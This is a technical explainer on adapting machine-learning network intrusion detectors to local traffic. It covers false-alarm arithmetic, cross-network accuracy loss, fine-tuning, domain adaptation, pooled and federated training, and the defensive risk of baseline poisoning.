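# Retraining machine-learning intrusion detection on local network traffic: gains in accuracy and the risk of learning an attacker's behaviour as normal

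## How a detector learns what is normal, and why false alarms decide its value

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a network or a computer for signs of an attack and raises alarms for people to investigate. Organisations run them behind their firewalls because no firewall stops everything and some attackers log in with stolen passwords. Many use machine learning. The most relevant here are anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it.

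Normal activity on a hospital's network looks little like normal activity on a bank's, so a detector moved from one to the other can lose much of its accuracy. An anomaly detector therefore needs a local baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour learned from the network it protects. Training on local traffic can remove many false alarms, but it also gives anyone who can send traffic on that network some influence over what the detector learns. A patient attacker may use that influence to make an attack look normal.

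### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

The simplest way to detect an attack is to compare traffic with a list of known bad patterns, or signatures. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an email attachment named "freepics.exe", a sign of a known piece of malicious software. The comparison is fast, and the analyst who receives the alarm can read the rule that triggered it. But an attacker can evade this signature by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". A broader rule would catch both names, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules for security operations centres (the teams that handle an organisation's alarms), found that rules matching a generalised characteristic significantly increased analysts' workload.

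A classifier, such as an email spam filter, learns from examples that people have labelled as harmless or malicious. Training finds the combinations of properties that separate the two. Musser and Garriott (2021), in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, point out that researchers have studied such methods for decades to detect intrusions and malicious software as well as spam. A classifier can recognise a new variant of an attack if it resembles the labelled examples, but training provides much less basis for recognising a kind of attack that nobody has labelled.

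Anomaly detectors need no examples of attacks, which makes them attractive against new ones. Similarly, a bank may query a card payment from a country where the customer has never shopped, because it knows the customer's habits even if it knows nothing about the thief. But plenty of unusual activity is harmless. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that transfers large files once a month. If the job does not run while the detector is learning, it will probably set off an alarm when it next runs. Most commercial systems combine several detection methods, so an organisation rarely has to choose only one.

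### From traffic to a score, and from a score to an alarm

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header, which gives the sender, the receiver and the length, and a payload, which carries the content. Encryption now hides most payloads, so many detectors work from the headers. They usually group packets into flows. A flow is the set of packets that pass between the same two addresses and ports, under the same protocol, within some stretch of time. For each flow, software computes features, which are numbers such as the duration, the bytes sent in each direction and the average time between packets. A visit to a web page and a nightly backup have very different features, but the detector cannot tell a backup from a theft if their features are identical.

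The baseline can be as simple as an average. In the NIST guide's example, web activity makes up 13% of the traffic at an organisation's internet border during working hours. Suppose that this share has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An hour in which it reaches 21% then lies four standard deviations from the mean, and the detector can use that distance as its score:

z = |x − μ| / σ = |21 − 13| / 2 = 4

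With many features, the baseline can be the average c of all the flows in the training data, and the score of a new flow x is its distance from that average, ‖x − c‖. Engineers first divide each feature by its standard deviation, since otherwise byte counts in the millions would dominate the distance. More elaborate detectors use a neural network instead. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses the features of each flow and then reconstructs them. After training on normal traffic, it reconstructs similar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the score.

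The detector raises an alarm when an event's score exceeds a threshold. Operators commonly set the threshold by running the detector on harmless traffic kept out of training and choosing a value that only a small share of the events' scores, say 0.1%, exceed. This share is the false positive rate. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Better features or a better baseline can reduce both.

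The false-alarm rate also may not stay at the level the operator set. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of detectors that use records of activity on individual computers, found that a threshold set on harmless validation data does not necessarily produce a stable number of false alarms. The audit did not cover network detectors, but setting a threshold from past network flows relies on the same assumption that future ones will be similar.

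Most of this scheme goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Its premise was that exploiting a system requires using it abnormally, so a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour should expose an intruder. One of Denning's tests is the distance in standard deviations shown above. She noted that for any distribution, at most 1/d² of the values lie more than d standard deviations from the mean, or 6.25% when d = 4. She also suggested giving recent observations more weight than old ones, so the 1987 paper already contained the idea of a continually updated baseline.

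Her guarantee of 6.25% still allows as many as 62,500 false alarms a day on a network with a million harmless daily events. If the values followed a bell curve, the same threshold would produce about 63. Network traffic seldom follows a bell curve, because a few transfers are enormous, so an operator can only find out where the number falls between those two figures by measuring it on the network itself.

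### Why a small false positive rate can still be too large

On a network that carries a million flows a day, 10 of them malicious, a detector that catches 99% of attacks would raise an average of 9.9 correct alarms a day. If its false positive rate is 1%, it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, because 999,990 of the flows are harmless. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, would be 9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9), or about 0.1%, so an analyst would have to open roughly a thousand alarms to find one attack.

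In general, if π is the share of events that are malicious, D the share of attacks detected and F the false positive rate,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, F dominates the result. For the network just described:

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 50% |

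The detection rate affects precision much less than the false positive rate does. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a detector that catches only 70% of attacks has a precision of 6.5%, against 9% for one that catches 99%. Cutting false alarms tenfold raises precision far more than any possible improvement in detection, which is the main reason defenders want to train on local traffic.

The same arithmetic explains how a detector can look excellent in a publication and be useless in practice. Researchers often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks detected. On a test dataset in which half the flows are attacks, the detector with a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.99. On the million-flow network, the same detector's F1 score is 0.002, solely because attacks make up a much smaller proportion of the flows.

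The argument goes back to a 1999 conference paper, which Axelsson reworked as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy, well known from medical testing, is to overlook how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive result. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is 99% accurate, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people are so much more numerous. Axelsson applied this to computer security by imagining a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the same false positive rate means that 58% of the alarms are real. Axelsson compared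 this requirement with the few test results then available and found that several detectors missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand.

Those results are old, but the gap remains in some recent work. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports a neural classifier that finds about 98.8% of the attacks in a public dataset with a false positive rate of about 2.0%, down from 5.5% for an older method. The paper estimates that, at 50,000 flows an hour, this would cut false alerts from roughly 2,750 an hour to 1,000. Even with this improvement, there would be 24,000 false alerts a day, and the false positive rate is still about 2,000 times the one Axelsson asked for.

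The number of false alarms people can tolerate is less certain. Axelsson assumed that operators stop trusting a system once half its alarms are false, a figure he took from research on power stations and other plants because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later did so with 51 participants, recruited mainly among computing students and security staff at a US university. Each judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. This share is the experiment's "false alarm rate", which is not the same measure as the false positive rate. The two groups recognised real attacks about equally well, but median precision was 0.80 in the 50% group and 0.33 in the 86% group, which also took about 40% longer.

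Much of that fall in precision is probably due to the base rate again. Even if the second group had judged each alarm as well as the first, its precision would have dropped to about 0.39, because it had only 7 real attacks among 43 false alarms. The share of correct decisions was nearly the same in both groups. The extra time is the more informative result, because both groups had the same number of alarms to review.

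Evidence from working analysts is scarcer. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of a US supercomputing facility, covering 2018 to 2022. The centre, which has nine staff, received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though from 2020 an automatic system dealt with some of them. About 0.01% of all alerts related to successful attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which the rule fired correctly, for example on an outdated version of Java, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. At least 27% were attacks that failed. Precision at this centre was therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and above 27% if failed attempts count too, so a precision figure means little unless its source specifies which definition it uses.

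These alerts came from predefined rules, not a learned detector, so the base-rate problem affects signatures too. Despite the large number of alerts, network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. Eleven examples in four years are far too few to train a classifier on, which helps to explain the continuing interest in methods that learn from normal traffic alone.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that analysts cope with such volumes by suppressing whole categories of alarm or skimming by severity label, which creates blind spots that a skilled attacker can use. The survey covers software that sorts alarms after a detector has raised them, and it identifies the base rate as still a primary driver of alert fatigue. Only a small subset of its 87 core studies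 tested their methods in production.

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* why operators so rarely used anomaly detectors after two decades of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. An anomaly detector has to treat everything outside its training data as suspect, so that data must cover the whole range of normal activity. Traffic varies too much from hour to hour to safely assume that it does. Every false alarm also takes up an analyst's time, whereas an online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book. A high score shows that a flow is unusual but not what happened, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. To improve the method, they advised researchers to aim at narrower kinds of attack and examine what their detectors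 respond to. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still cites their criticism, together with Axelsson's, to describe a structural weakness of traditional detectors.

### Drift, evasion and poisoning

Normal traffic changes over time, and this drift makes a good baseline outdated. For example, when an organisation moves its email to an outside provider or half its staff begin to work from home, flows that were rare in January can be routine by June. Drift happens even without an attacker, and it can make a carefully chosen threshold unsuitable. If it raises the false positive rate on the million-flow network from 0.01% to 0.1%, analysts receive about 900 more false alarms every day and precision falls from 9% to 1%.

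Attackers can also try to defeat the detector, through evasion or baseline poisoning. Evasion means disguising an attack so that an unchanged detector misses it, as with the renamed attachment. Baseline poisoning means feeding a detector traffic that shifts its baseline until it accepts an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers the two separately, as the OECD's summary of it shows. The distinction matters to defenders because an attacker who relies on evasion has to stay within the detector's existing limits, which may make the attack slow or ineffective, while poisoning changes those limits. Poisoning is possible only where the detector learns from traffic that the attacker can influence.

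Updating a detector to keep up with changes in the network also gives attackers a way to influence what it learns. Scarfone and Mell described this dilemma in 2007. A static profile, which stays the same until someone orders a new one, eventually becomes inaccurate. A dynamic profile adjusts constantly to new events, but an attacker can begin with small amounts of malicious activity and increase them slowly enough for the detector to absorb each step as normal. Axelsson had already listed among the problems of anomaly detection that an attacker might teach the system to accept illegitimate activity. Rebuilding a static profile every few months does not remove this risk, since each new profile also comes from recent traffic, and an attacker who is already on the network will have contributed to it.

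## Adapting a detector trained elsewhere: what it loses on a new network and what local data recovers

Most organisations buy or download a detector that somebody else trained on another network's traffic. Before retraining it, an operator should run it unchanged on local traffic for a week or two, sending its alarms to a file instead of to the analysts. The results show how much local data could improve the detector and provide the baseline needed to tell later whether retraining helped.

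### Running the detector unchanged

Half of this test, measuring the false positive rate, needs no labels. When only 10 flows in a million are malicious, the share of all flows that raise an alarm is almost exactly the false positive rate, so a detector that flags 3,000 of a million flows has a false positive rate of about 0.3%. An attack that produces thousands of flows, such as a scan of every port, would make this estimate inaccurate, so an analyst should read a random hundred of the alarms to see what causes them. The number of false alarms per day is more useful than the percentage because an operator can compare it with the number that the staff can investigate. *Ruling the Unruly* rated detection rules in this way, using about 30 million alerts from 390 days.

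Measuring how many attacks the detector misses is harder, because few networks have local examples of attacks to test it on. *ConCap* (2025) presents a tool that generates attack traffic. In one experiment, its developers recorded about 20 GB of traffic on a real network with about 50 active hosts and verified that it contained no malicious activity. They trained detectors on this traffic combined with attack flows, which were either generated by the tool or recorded from attacks staged between two laptops on the same network. They concluded that the generated flows were compatible with the real network's. An operator can use the same kind of mixture as a test set, although it covers only the kinds of attack someone chose to generate.

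The same detector can have very different false positive rates on two sets of traffic. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which describes an open-source detector for organisations with few resources, reports a rate of 0.017% on one recording and 6.61% on another. On a network with a million harmless flows a day, these rates would produce 170 and 66,100 daily false alarms. The lower rate is imprecise because it is based on only 2 false alarms among 12,077 harmless events, but that imprecision could not plausibly explain so large a difference.

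### Four small detectors on two unfamiliar networks

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, July 2026) examined this loss in detectors small enough to run on the industrial "internet of things", the networked sensors and controllers in factories and power plants. The researchers trained the detectors on Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset recorded on a testbed with fourteen kinds of attack, then ran them without retraining on two other public datasets. Gotham 2025 contains the traffic of 104 devices, and attacks made up 10.6% of the sample used in the study. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 comes from a testbed for industrial control, with 7.3% attacks.

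All four detectors are classifiers. One is a decision tree, which classifies using a series of at most ten yes-or-no questions. The other three are small neural networks of common designs: one feed-forward, one convolutional and one recurrent.

The three datasets record different properties of the traffic, which limited the detectors to the source and destination ports, the protocol and four flags that mark the stages of a TCP connection. A port is a number that usually indicates the service in use, such as 443 for encrypted web pages. Hakim and colleagues replaced each port number with one of four broad categories, which gave them 16 yes-or-no features in total. WUSTL does not record the flags, so those four features were always zero in that dataset.

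On held-out traffic from Edge-IIoTset, every detector had an F1 score of about 0.97 and flagged less than 1% of harmless traffic. The table shows how the detectors performed on traffic from other sources. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision, detection rates and attack shares that Hakim and colleagues published.

| Detector | F1 on Gotham | Harmless traffic flagged on Gotham | F1 on WUSTL | Harmless traffic flagged on WUSTL |
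|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.180 | 56% | 0.134 | 99% |
| Feed-forward network | 0.253 | 36% | 0.104 | 99% |
| Convolutional network | 0.192 | 39% | 0.102 | 98% |
| Recurrent network | 0.275 | 34% | 0.093 | 99% |
| Flagging everything | 0.192 | 100% | 0.136 | 100% |

As the last row shows, a program that flags every flow would have an F1 score of 0.136 on WUSTL, which is higher than any of the four detectors scored there. A false positive rate of 99% shows that a detector is useless more clearly than an F1 score of 0.13 does. On a network with a million flows a day, the decision tree would raise about 7,000 false alarms a day at its home false positive rate and 560,000 at its Gotham rate.

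Hakim and colleagues retrained each detector five times from different random starting points, and all of them still did badly on Gotham, so bad luck in training does not explain the loss. The feed-forward and recurrent networks scored highest on Gotham but did not resist evasion better. Their accuracy fell by 88 percentage points when the researchers altered 100 test examples to mislead them, while the other two detectors lost about 45 points. This was a single run on a small sample, so only the large gap between the two pairs is meaningful.

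The study also compared tests on samples with the natural proportions of attacks and harmless events to tests on "balanced" samples, which have equal numbers of each. Researchers often use balanced samples to evaluate detectors. On these, every detector scored higher on WUSTL than on Gotham (0.530 against 0.171 for the decision tree). With the natural proportions, the order was reversed. The paper concludes that the choice of test can change which network appears harder.

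That is true in principle, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The published accuracy, precision and detection rates imply that attacks made up only about 10% of the "balanced" Gotham sample and 37% of the WUSTL one. A higher proportion of attacks raises the F1 score even when a detector's detection and false positive rates stay the same. If both samples had been half attacks and those rates had not changed, the decision tree and the convolutional network would still have scored higher on WUSTL, but the other two detectors would have scored higher on Gotham. Detection rate and false positive rate are safer measures for comparing networks, since neither depends on the proportion of attacks in the sample.

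### Why the accuracy does not carry over

Detectors may do worse on a new network partly because they rely on port numbers. In 2021 Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen showed that classifiers could score highly on a popular dataset using the destination port alone, a shortcut that works only as long as attacks keep using the same ports. Hakim and colleagues introduced their four port categories to remove this shortcut, but their detectors still relied mainly on port information. The five most influential features were all port categories, and together they accounted for 83% of the total feature contribution in the decision tree and 73% in the feed-forward network. The tree relied most on the absence of a destination port, which was a feature of 40.5% of the attack traffic in the training dataset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

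This explains missed attacks better than false alarms. The tree caught 97.6% of the attacks on WUSTL and also flagged nearly all the harmless traffic. If its main sign of an attack hardly ever appears there, it should have missed attacks instead. The researchers also did not train a version without port features. A 2026 study of industrial networks that they cite, by Bilal and colleagues, did leave out ports and addresses, and a model trained on one dataset still lost up to 30 points of F1 on another. Ports can therefore be only part of the cause.

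The limited features may also be part of the reason. The sixteen used here can distinguish at most 1,024 types of traffic, and only 64 on WUSTL, where the flags are missing. If most of a factory's harmless traffic falls into a few of those types, misclassifying one common type is enough to flag most of the network's traffic. Detectors with richer features may lose less than these four did.

Anomaly detectors can also lose accuracy on a new network, even though they never learn which ports attackers use. Verkerken (2025), in *Towards Secure and Generalizable Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, includes a test of four of them, first published in 2021. They did well on the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset, but their accuracy fell by 25.63% on average on a related one, CSE-CIC-IDS-2018. The transfer should have been easy, because the same software imitated the habits of harmless users in both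 datasets. The main change was from a network of 14 machines to one of 500 in Amazon's cloud, and real organisations differ from each other far more than that.

A detector can also miss more attacks when it moves to a new network. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained classifiers on one of those two datasets and tested them on the other, in both directions. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.776 when it moved from the 2017 data to the 2018 data but only 0.459 in the opposite direction. XGBoost, another tree-based method, had a precision of 99.6% on the 2018 data but found only 23.5% of the attacks. An operator who counted only false alarms would not notice the missed attacks, so the first test needs to include some attacks as well.

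Even a new service on a familiar network can have a similar effect. In *Toward a Reliable Evaluation of Machine Learning Schemes for Network-Based Intrusion Detection*, Viegas, Santin and Tedeschi (2023) trained a random forest on traffic from a controlled network. When they introduced services it had not seen, its false positive rate rose to 13%. Changing the content of familiar services made little difference. They concluded that a detector needs a model update for each environment where it operates. The operator has to decide how large that update should be, and the options below run from the least to the most demanding.

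### Resetting the threshold

The least demanding way to adapt a detector is to keep the model unchanged and reset its threshold using some days of local traffic that the operator assumes to be nearly all harmless. This requires no labels and very little computing.

Setting the threshold on local traffic can require a lot of data, though. If the operator wants a false positive rate F and has n harmless flows, about nF of them will lie above the threshold, and chance alone makes that number vary by roughly √(nF). With 100,000 flows and a target of 0.1%, about 100 flows will lie above it, give or take 10, so the true rate will probably be within 10% or so of the target. For a target of 0.001%, the same accuracy requires 10 million flows, which takes ten days to collect on the network with a million flows a day. In practice it takes longer, because flows come in bursts, and a hundred similar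 flows from one backup provide little more information than a single flow.

Setting a detector's threshold on harmless traffic works well under ideal conditions. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) set the thresholds of four detectors to give a false positive rate of 1% on harmless validation flows. On other flows from the same dataset, the measured rates were between 0.97% and 1.04%. The paper calls its results an upper limit on field performance rather than an estimate of it, because it assigned flows to the training and test sets at random, so both sets contain flows from the same period of activity.

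*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) found that a threshold estimated on clean traffic was no longer valid once the features that a sender can control had shifted. Its remedy, calibrating on shifted traffic as well and using fewer features, lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 points.

A more basic limit is that a new threshold cannot change the order of the scores. If a nightly backup scores higher than a data theft, any threshold high enough to stop alerts on the backup also misses the theft. Resetting the threshold helps a detector whose scores have all moved up or down together, but does little for one that no longer separates harmless traffic from attacks. The decision tree on WUSTL probably has this second problem, because at its original setting it flagged a slightly larger share of harmless flows than of attacks.

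*Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) reports false positive rates from both before and after recalibration, which is rare. The detector had deteriorated because its developers compressed it to fit on small devices, not because it had moved to a new network. It flagged 56.3% of harmless records on average, and recalibrating the model's internal statistics reduced this to 33.3%. The uncompressed version flagged 28.6%, so recalibration reversed most of the increase caused by compression but did not correct the detector's original error rate.

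Operators can also leave the detector unchanged and filter its alarms. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) did this with detectors that use activity records from individual computers. Grouping related alarms cut one detector's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. This is a larger reduction than some forms of retraining achieve, and the detector learns nothing from local traffic. However, a 10% rate still produces 100,000 false alarms per million harmless events, which is far too many.

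### Fine-tuning on a few local labels

Fine-tuning is training an existing model further on a small set of new examples. Analysts label a sample of local flows as harmless or malicious. Engineers then train the model on these flows in small steps, so that the new examples adjust what it has learned without erasing it, and test it on local flows from later days.

Hakim and colleagues tried this with four detectors on Gotham. They reserved half of their sample for testing and drew between 592 and 14,805 labelled examples at a time from the other half. The decision tree did not improve until it had all 14,805 examples, when its F1 score rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The recurrent network reached 0.585 with only 2,961 examples but fell to 0.429 with 14,805. The feed-forward network rose only from 0.264 to 0.289, and the convolutional network did not improve at all.

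The tree may have succeeded more because of how it was retrained than because of the type of model. The researchers rebuilt it from all the original training data plus the new examples, while the neural networks saw only the new examples during fine-tuning. The comparison between the recurrent and the convolutional network is fairer, because both went through the same procedure. The researchers suspect that the recurrent network got worse because of how they weighted attacks against harmless examples, which changed with each sample, but they did not test this.

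They give only F1 scores for these experiments, but these scores limit how high the false positive rate could be. Attacks made up about 10% of the test data. At that proportion, a detector with an F1 score of 0.638 cannot have a false positive rate above about 13%, even if it finds every attack. The tree's rate before fine-tuning was about 57%. On the million-flow network, fine-tuning would have cut false alarms from about 570,000 a day to at most about 130,000, a large improvement but still too many for the detector to be usable.

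The labels are also harder to get than they may appear. Attacks made up 10% of the examples, so the 2,961 that helped the recurrent network included about 300 attacks, and the 14,805 that helped the tree included about 1,500. The supercomputing centre described earlier recorded 11 successful attacks in four years. Most operators would have to use failed attempts or generated attacks instead, and the detector would then learn to recognise those.

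More labels do not help if the sample leaves out a service that the network uses. For example, flows labelled in the first week of the month will not include a job that runs only in the last week. *IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 earlier detectors lost an average of 55 F1 points on other datasets, and still lost more than 34 after fine-tuning on 5% of the new data.

### Aligning two networks without local labels

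Domain adaptation is meant to work without local labels. Engineers look for a transformation that makes labelled traffic from the old network overlap with unlabelled traffic from the new one. They then train a classifier on the transformed old traffic and apply it to the transformed new traffic. This method assumes that attacks look alike on both networks once the differences between the networks have been removed.

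Wang (2026), in *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, applies the idea to a gas pipeline and a water storage system. The method has five steps:

1. Standardise the features of each network and compress them to the same number of dimensions, since the two systems record different features.
2. Sort each network's traffic into clusters, and represent each cluster by its most central example.
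3. Match every cluster on the new network with the most similar cluster on the old one.
4. Find a transformation that brings matched examples close together while still separating harmless traffic from attacks on the old network.
5. Train a classifier on the transformed old traffic and use it to label the new traffic.

Step 4 minimises the sum

L_class + λ · Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖² + γ‖A‖²

Here A is the transformation, L_class is the classifier's error on the old network, and h_i and h_j are a matched pair of examples after transformation. The last term keeps the transformation simple. The constants λ and γ set the balance among the three aims.

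Wang reports accuracy up to 49% higher than that of five other methods, with the clustering step adding up to 26% on some tasks. But accuracy is a poor guide when attacks are rare, since a detector that never raises an alarm would be 99.999% accurate on the million-flow network. An operator cannot tell from an increase in accuracy whether the number of false alarms rose or fell.

Judging from its steps, the method could fail in two ways. Step 3 assigns every local cluster to a cluster on the old network, even if nothing there resembles it, so a harmless new service may be matched to an attack because that was the closest match available. Step 1 compresses each network's data separately, so the first dimension for the pipeline may not measure anything like the first dimension for the water system.

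Other methods compare the two networks' traffic as a whole. Varghese and Taghiyarrenani (2025), in *Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks with Domain-Adaptive Multi-Modal Learning*, give each network its own small neural network, which translates that network's features into a shared form. Training reduces a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = ‖ average of φ(z) on network 1 − average of φ(z) on network 2 ‖²

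If φ(z) were z, this would be the squared distance between the two averages. A richer φ makes the measure respond to differences in spread and shape too, so it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. Their method also uses labels from both networks, so it suits an organisation that has some labelled local traffic but records different features from other organisations.

Making the distributions identical can be a mistake if attacks are much more common in one of them. In the data that Varghese and Taghiyarrenani used, attacks make up 79.7% of one dataset and 15.5% of another. If an engineer aligned the first dataset perfectly with an ordinary company's unlabelled traffic, a classifier that had learned to flag 79.7% of the old traffic would also flag 79.7% of the company's traffic, nearly all of it harmless. Engineers can reduce this risk by aligning only the harmless traffic,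 but they then have to assume that the unlabelled local traffic contains hardly any attacks. An anomaly detector trained locally relies on the same assumption and needs no data from another network.

### Training from scratch on local traffic

The most thorough option is to discard the old model and train an anomaly detector on local traffic alone. The operator records traffic for some days or weeks, removes anything known to be malicious, then trains the detector and sets its threshold. This method doesn't need labelled attacks, but the recording must be mostly free of attacks and long enough to cover the normal range of traffic on the network.

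*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent detector of this type. For each server, it learns a set of boxes, each giving permitted ranges for several features. For example, a harmless encrypted web connection with an average packet length of 512 bytes and 14 packets sent might produce a box that allows average lengths of 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 packets sent. A flow that fits none of the server's boxes raises an alarm. Analysts can read the boxes as ordinary rules and delete any that look wrong, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network.

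The researchers trained the detector on CIC-IDS-2017, which covers five days of traffic in a simulated office. After training on only Monday's harmless traffic, it had an F1 score of 97.55% on test data with attacks from the whole week. Training on all five days raised this to 99.65%. Two classifiers trained on labelled traffic up to the end of Tuesday scored only 78.57% and 63.29%, which is not surprising because most of the attacks came later in the week. The 99.65% score is probably somewhat inflated, because the test flows came from the same five days as the training flows.

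Here too, the F1 score doesn't show the false positive rate, which matters most to an operator. The test set contained equal numbers of harmless and malicious flows, so an F1 score of 97.55% is compatible with any false positive rate from zero to about 5%, depending on how many of the errors were false alarms rather than missed attacks. On the million-flow network, that means anywhere from no false alarms to about 50,000 a day.

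Fu and colleagues report that the fully trained version accepted 99.66% of harmless flows, a false positive rate of 0.34%. The dataset contains 2.27 million harmless flows over five days, so this rate means about 1,500 false alarms a day in an office of 25 simulated users. On the million-flow network there would be 3,400, and with 10 malicious flows a day the detector's precision would be 0.3%, despite its F1 score of 99.65%. The classifiers that moved between industrial networks had false positive rates of 34% to 99%, at least a hundred times higher. The datasets and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but such a large difference strongly supports learning the baseline locally.

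As the training data grew from one day to five, the average size of the boxes, on a normalised scale, rose from 0.12 to 0.68. Larger boxes accept more harmless traffic, which reduces false alarms, but an attack that looks like normal traffic is also more likely to fall inside them. The system later widens the boxes further when analysts mark alarms as false. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on trustworthy analysts, and they leave large-scale production traffic and manipulated feedback to future work.

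None of these studies measured a detector's false positive rate on a working network before and after local retraining. Their figures come from testbeds, simulated users and public recordings. They are strong evidence that a detector can get much worse on a new network, and they show that local data can recover much of the loss. An organisation would need its own before-and-after test to find out how many false alarms it would avoid by retraining.

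### One network's traffic or many customers'

A company that sells detectors to many customers can train one model on all their traffic. This helps because a service that is new to one customer may already appear in another's traffic. *An Adversarial Zero-Shot Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate IoT Traffic* (2026) tested transfer to a network from which the detector had no data. Training on a combination of source datasets gave the best result, with 66 missed attacks and 330 false alarms, while a model trained on a single source made more errors of both kinds. A pooled model is probably the better starting point for an organisation that has just installed its detector.

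A model trained on traffic pooled from many customers has to accept whatever is normal for any of them. If one customer regularly sends large archives to a foreign server at night, a model without local adjustments may learn to accept such transfers at every customer, even one where they would be a clear sign of theft.

Customers may also be unwilling to share their traffic. Federated learning lets them keep it by having each customer train a copy of the model locally and send only the parameter changes to a coordinator, which averages them. Pasdar, Kasra Kermanshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT*, combine this with local training for military networks. Each zone keeps most of the shared model fixed and trains small additional components, called adapters, on its own traffic. To reduce the labelling needed, the system also uses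 some of its own predictions as labels, so it may train on wrong ones.

They withheld three kinds of attack from the initial training and introduced them only at deployment. The system's accuracy on this unseen attack traffic was 83.16%, and 71.64% in a repeat on a second dataset. These figures do not measure how often the system would raise false alarms on harmless traffic.

Pooling also changes who can influence the detector. If an attacker supplies a share ν of the training data on one customer's network and that customer trains alone, only that customer's detector is affected. If 50 customers of equal size pool their data, the attacker's share falls to ν/50, so 5% becomes 0.1%, but it can now influence all 50 detectors. The attacker can also enter through the least protected customer. If each customer has a 2% chance of an intrusion in a given year, the chance that at least one of the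 50 has an intruder is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

In federated learning, dilution offers even less protection. The coordinator never sees the traffic, so an attacker who controls a participant can send changes that don't come from real traffic. With 50 equal participants, simple averaging divides each contribution by 50, but the attacker can cancel this by making its changes 50 times as large, unless the coordinator limits their size. Pasdar and colleagues acknowledge that such poisoning can degrade a shared detector, but leave protection against it to future work.

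One compromise is to take a shared model that the supplier has trained on checked data, freeze it, and learn only the threshold and the baseline of normal traffic on the customer's own network. The customer still benefits from the model's training on other networks, and an intruder on another network cannot alter the customer's baseline. An intruder on the customer's own network still can, and may already be there when recording of the baseline traffic begins.

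## Recording the first local baseline when an attacker may already be inside

The traffic recorded for a local baseline has to cover the network's normal activity and contain as few attacks as possible. A longer recording covers more of that activity but is also more likely to include an attack. If an intruder is already on the network when recording starts, even a short recording may contain the intruder's traffic.

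### How long to record

Most organisations' traffic follows a daily and a weekly rhythm, so a recording shorter than a week will leave out some ordinary activity. A two-week recording that starts on a random date has slightly less than an even chance of including a monthly job such as payroll. A five-week recording will always include it, but usually only once, which leaves no second example for testing whether the detector now accepts it.

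Extending the recording until quarterly or annual jobs have run is rarely practical. The operator can instead ask the IT department for its schedule of automated jobs and write an exception for each rare one, limited to the machines, account and hours involved. *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, a joint guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners (2024), recommends defining the behaviour of automated tools in similar terms.

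The recording can be used to estimate how complete it is. If 2,100 of the 7 million flows in a week were each the only one of its kind, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, implies that about 0.03% of the next flows (2,100 / 7,000,000) will be of a kind the detector has never seen. On the million-flow network, that is about 300 flows a day. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (2009), Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues used a related measure, dividing the number of new byte strings in each ten-minute window by the number of distinct strings seen so far. On two university servers, this ratio levelled off after about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Neither measure can reveal a job that runs on the last day of the month, because both depend on future traffic resembling what the detector has just recorded.

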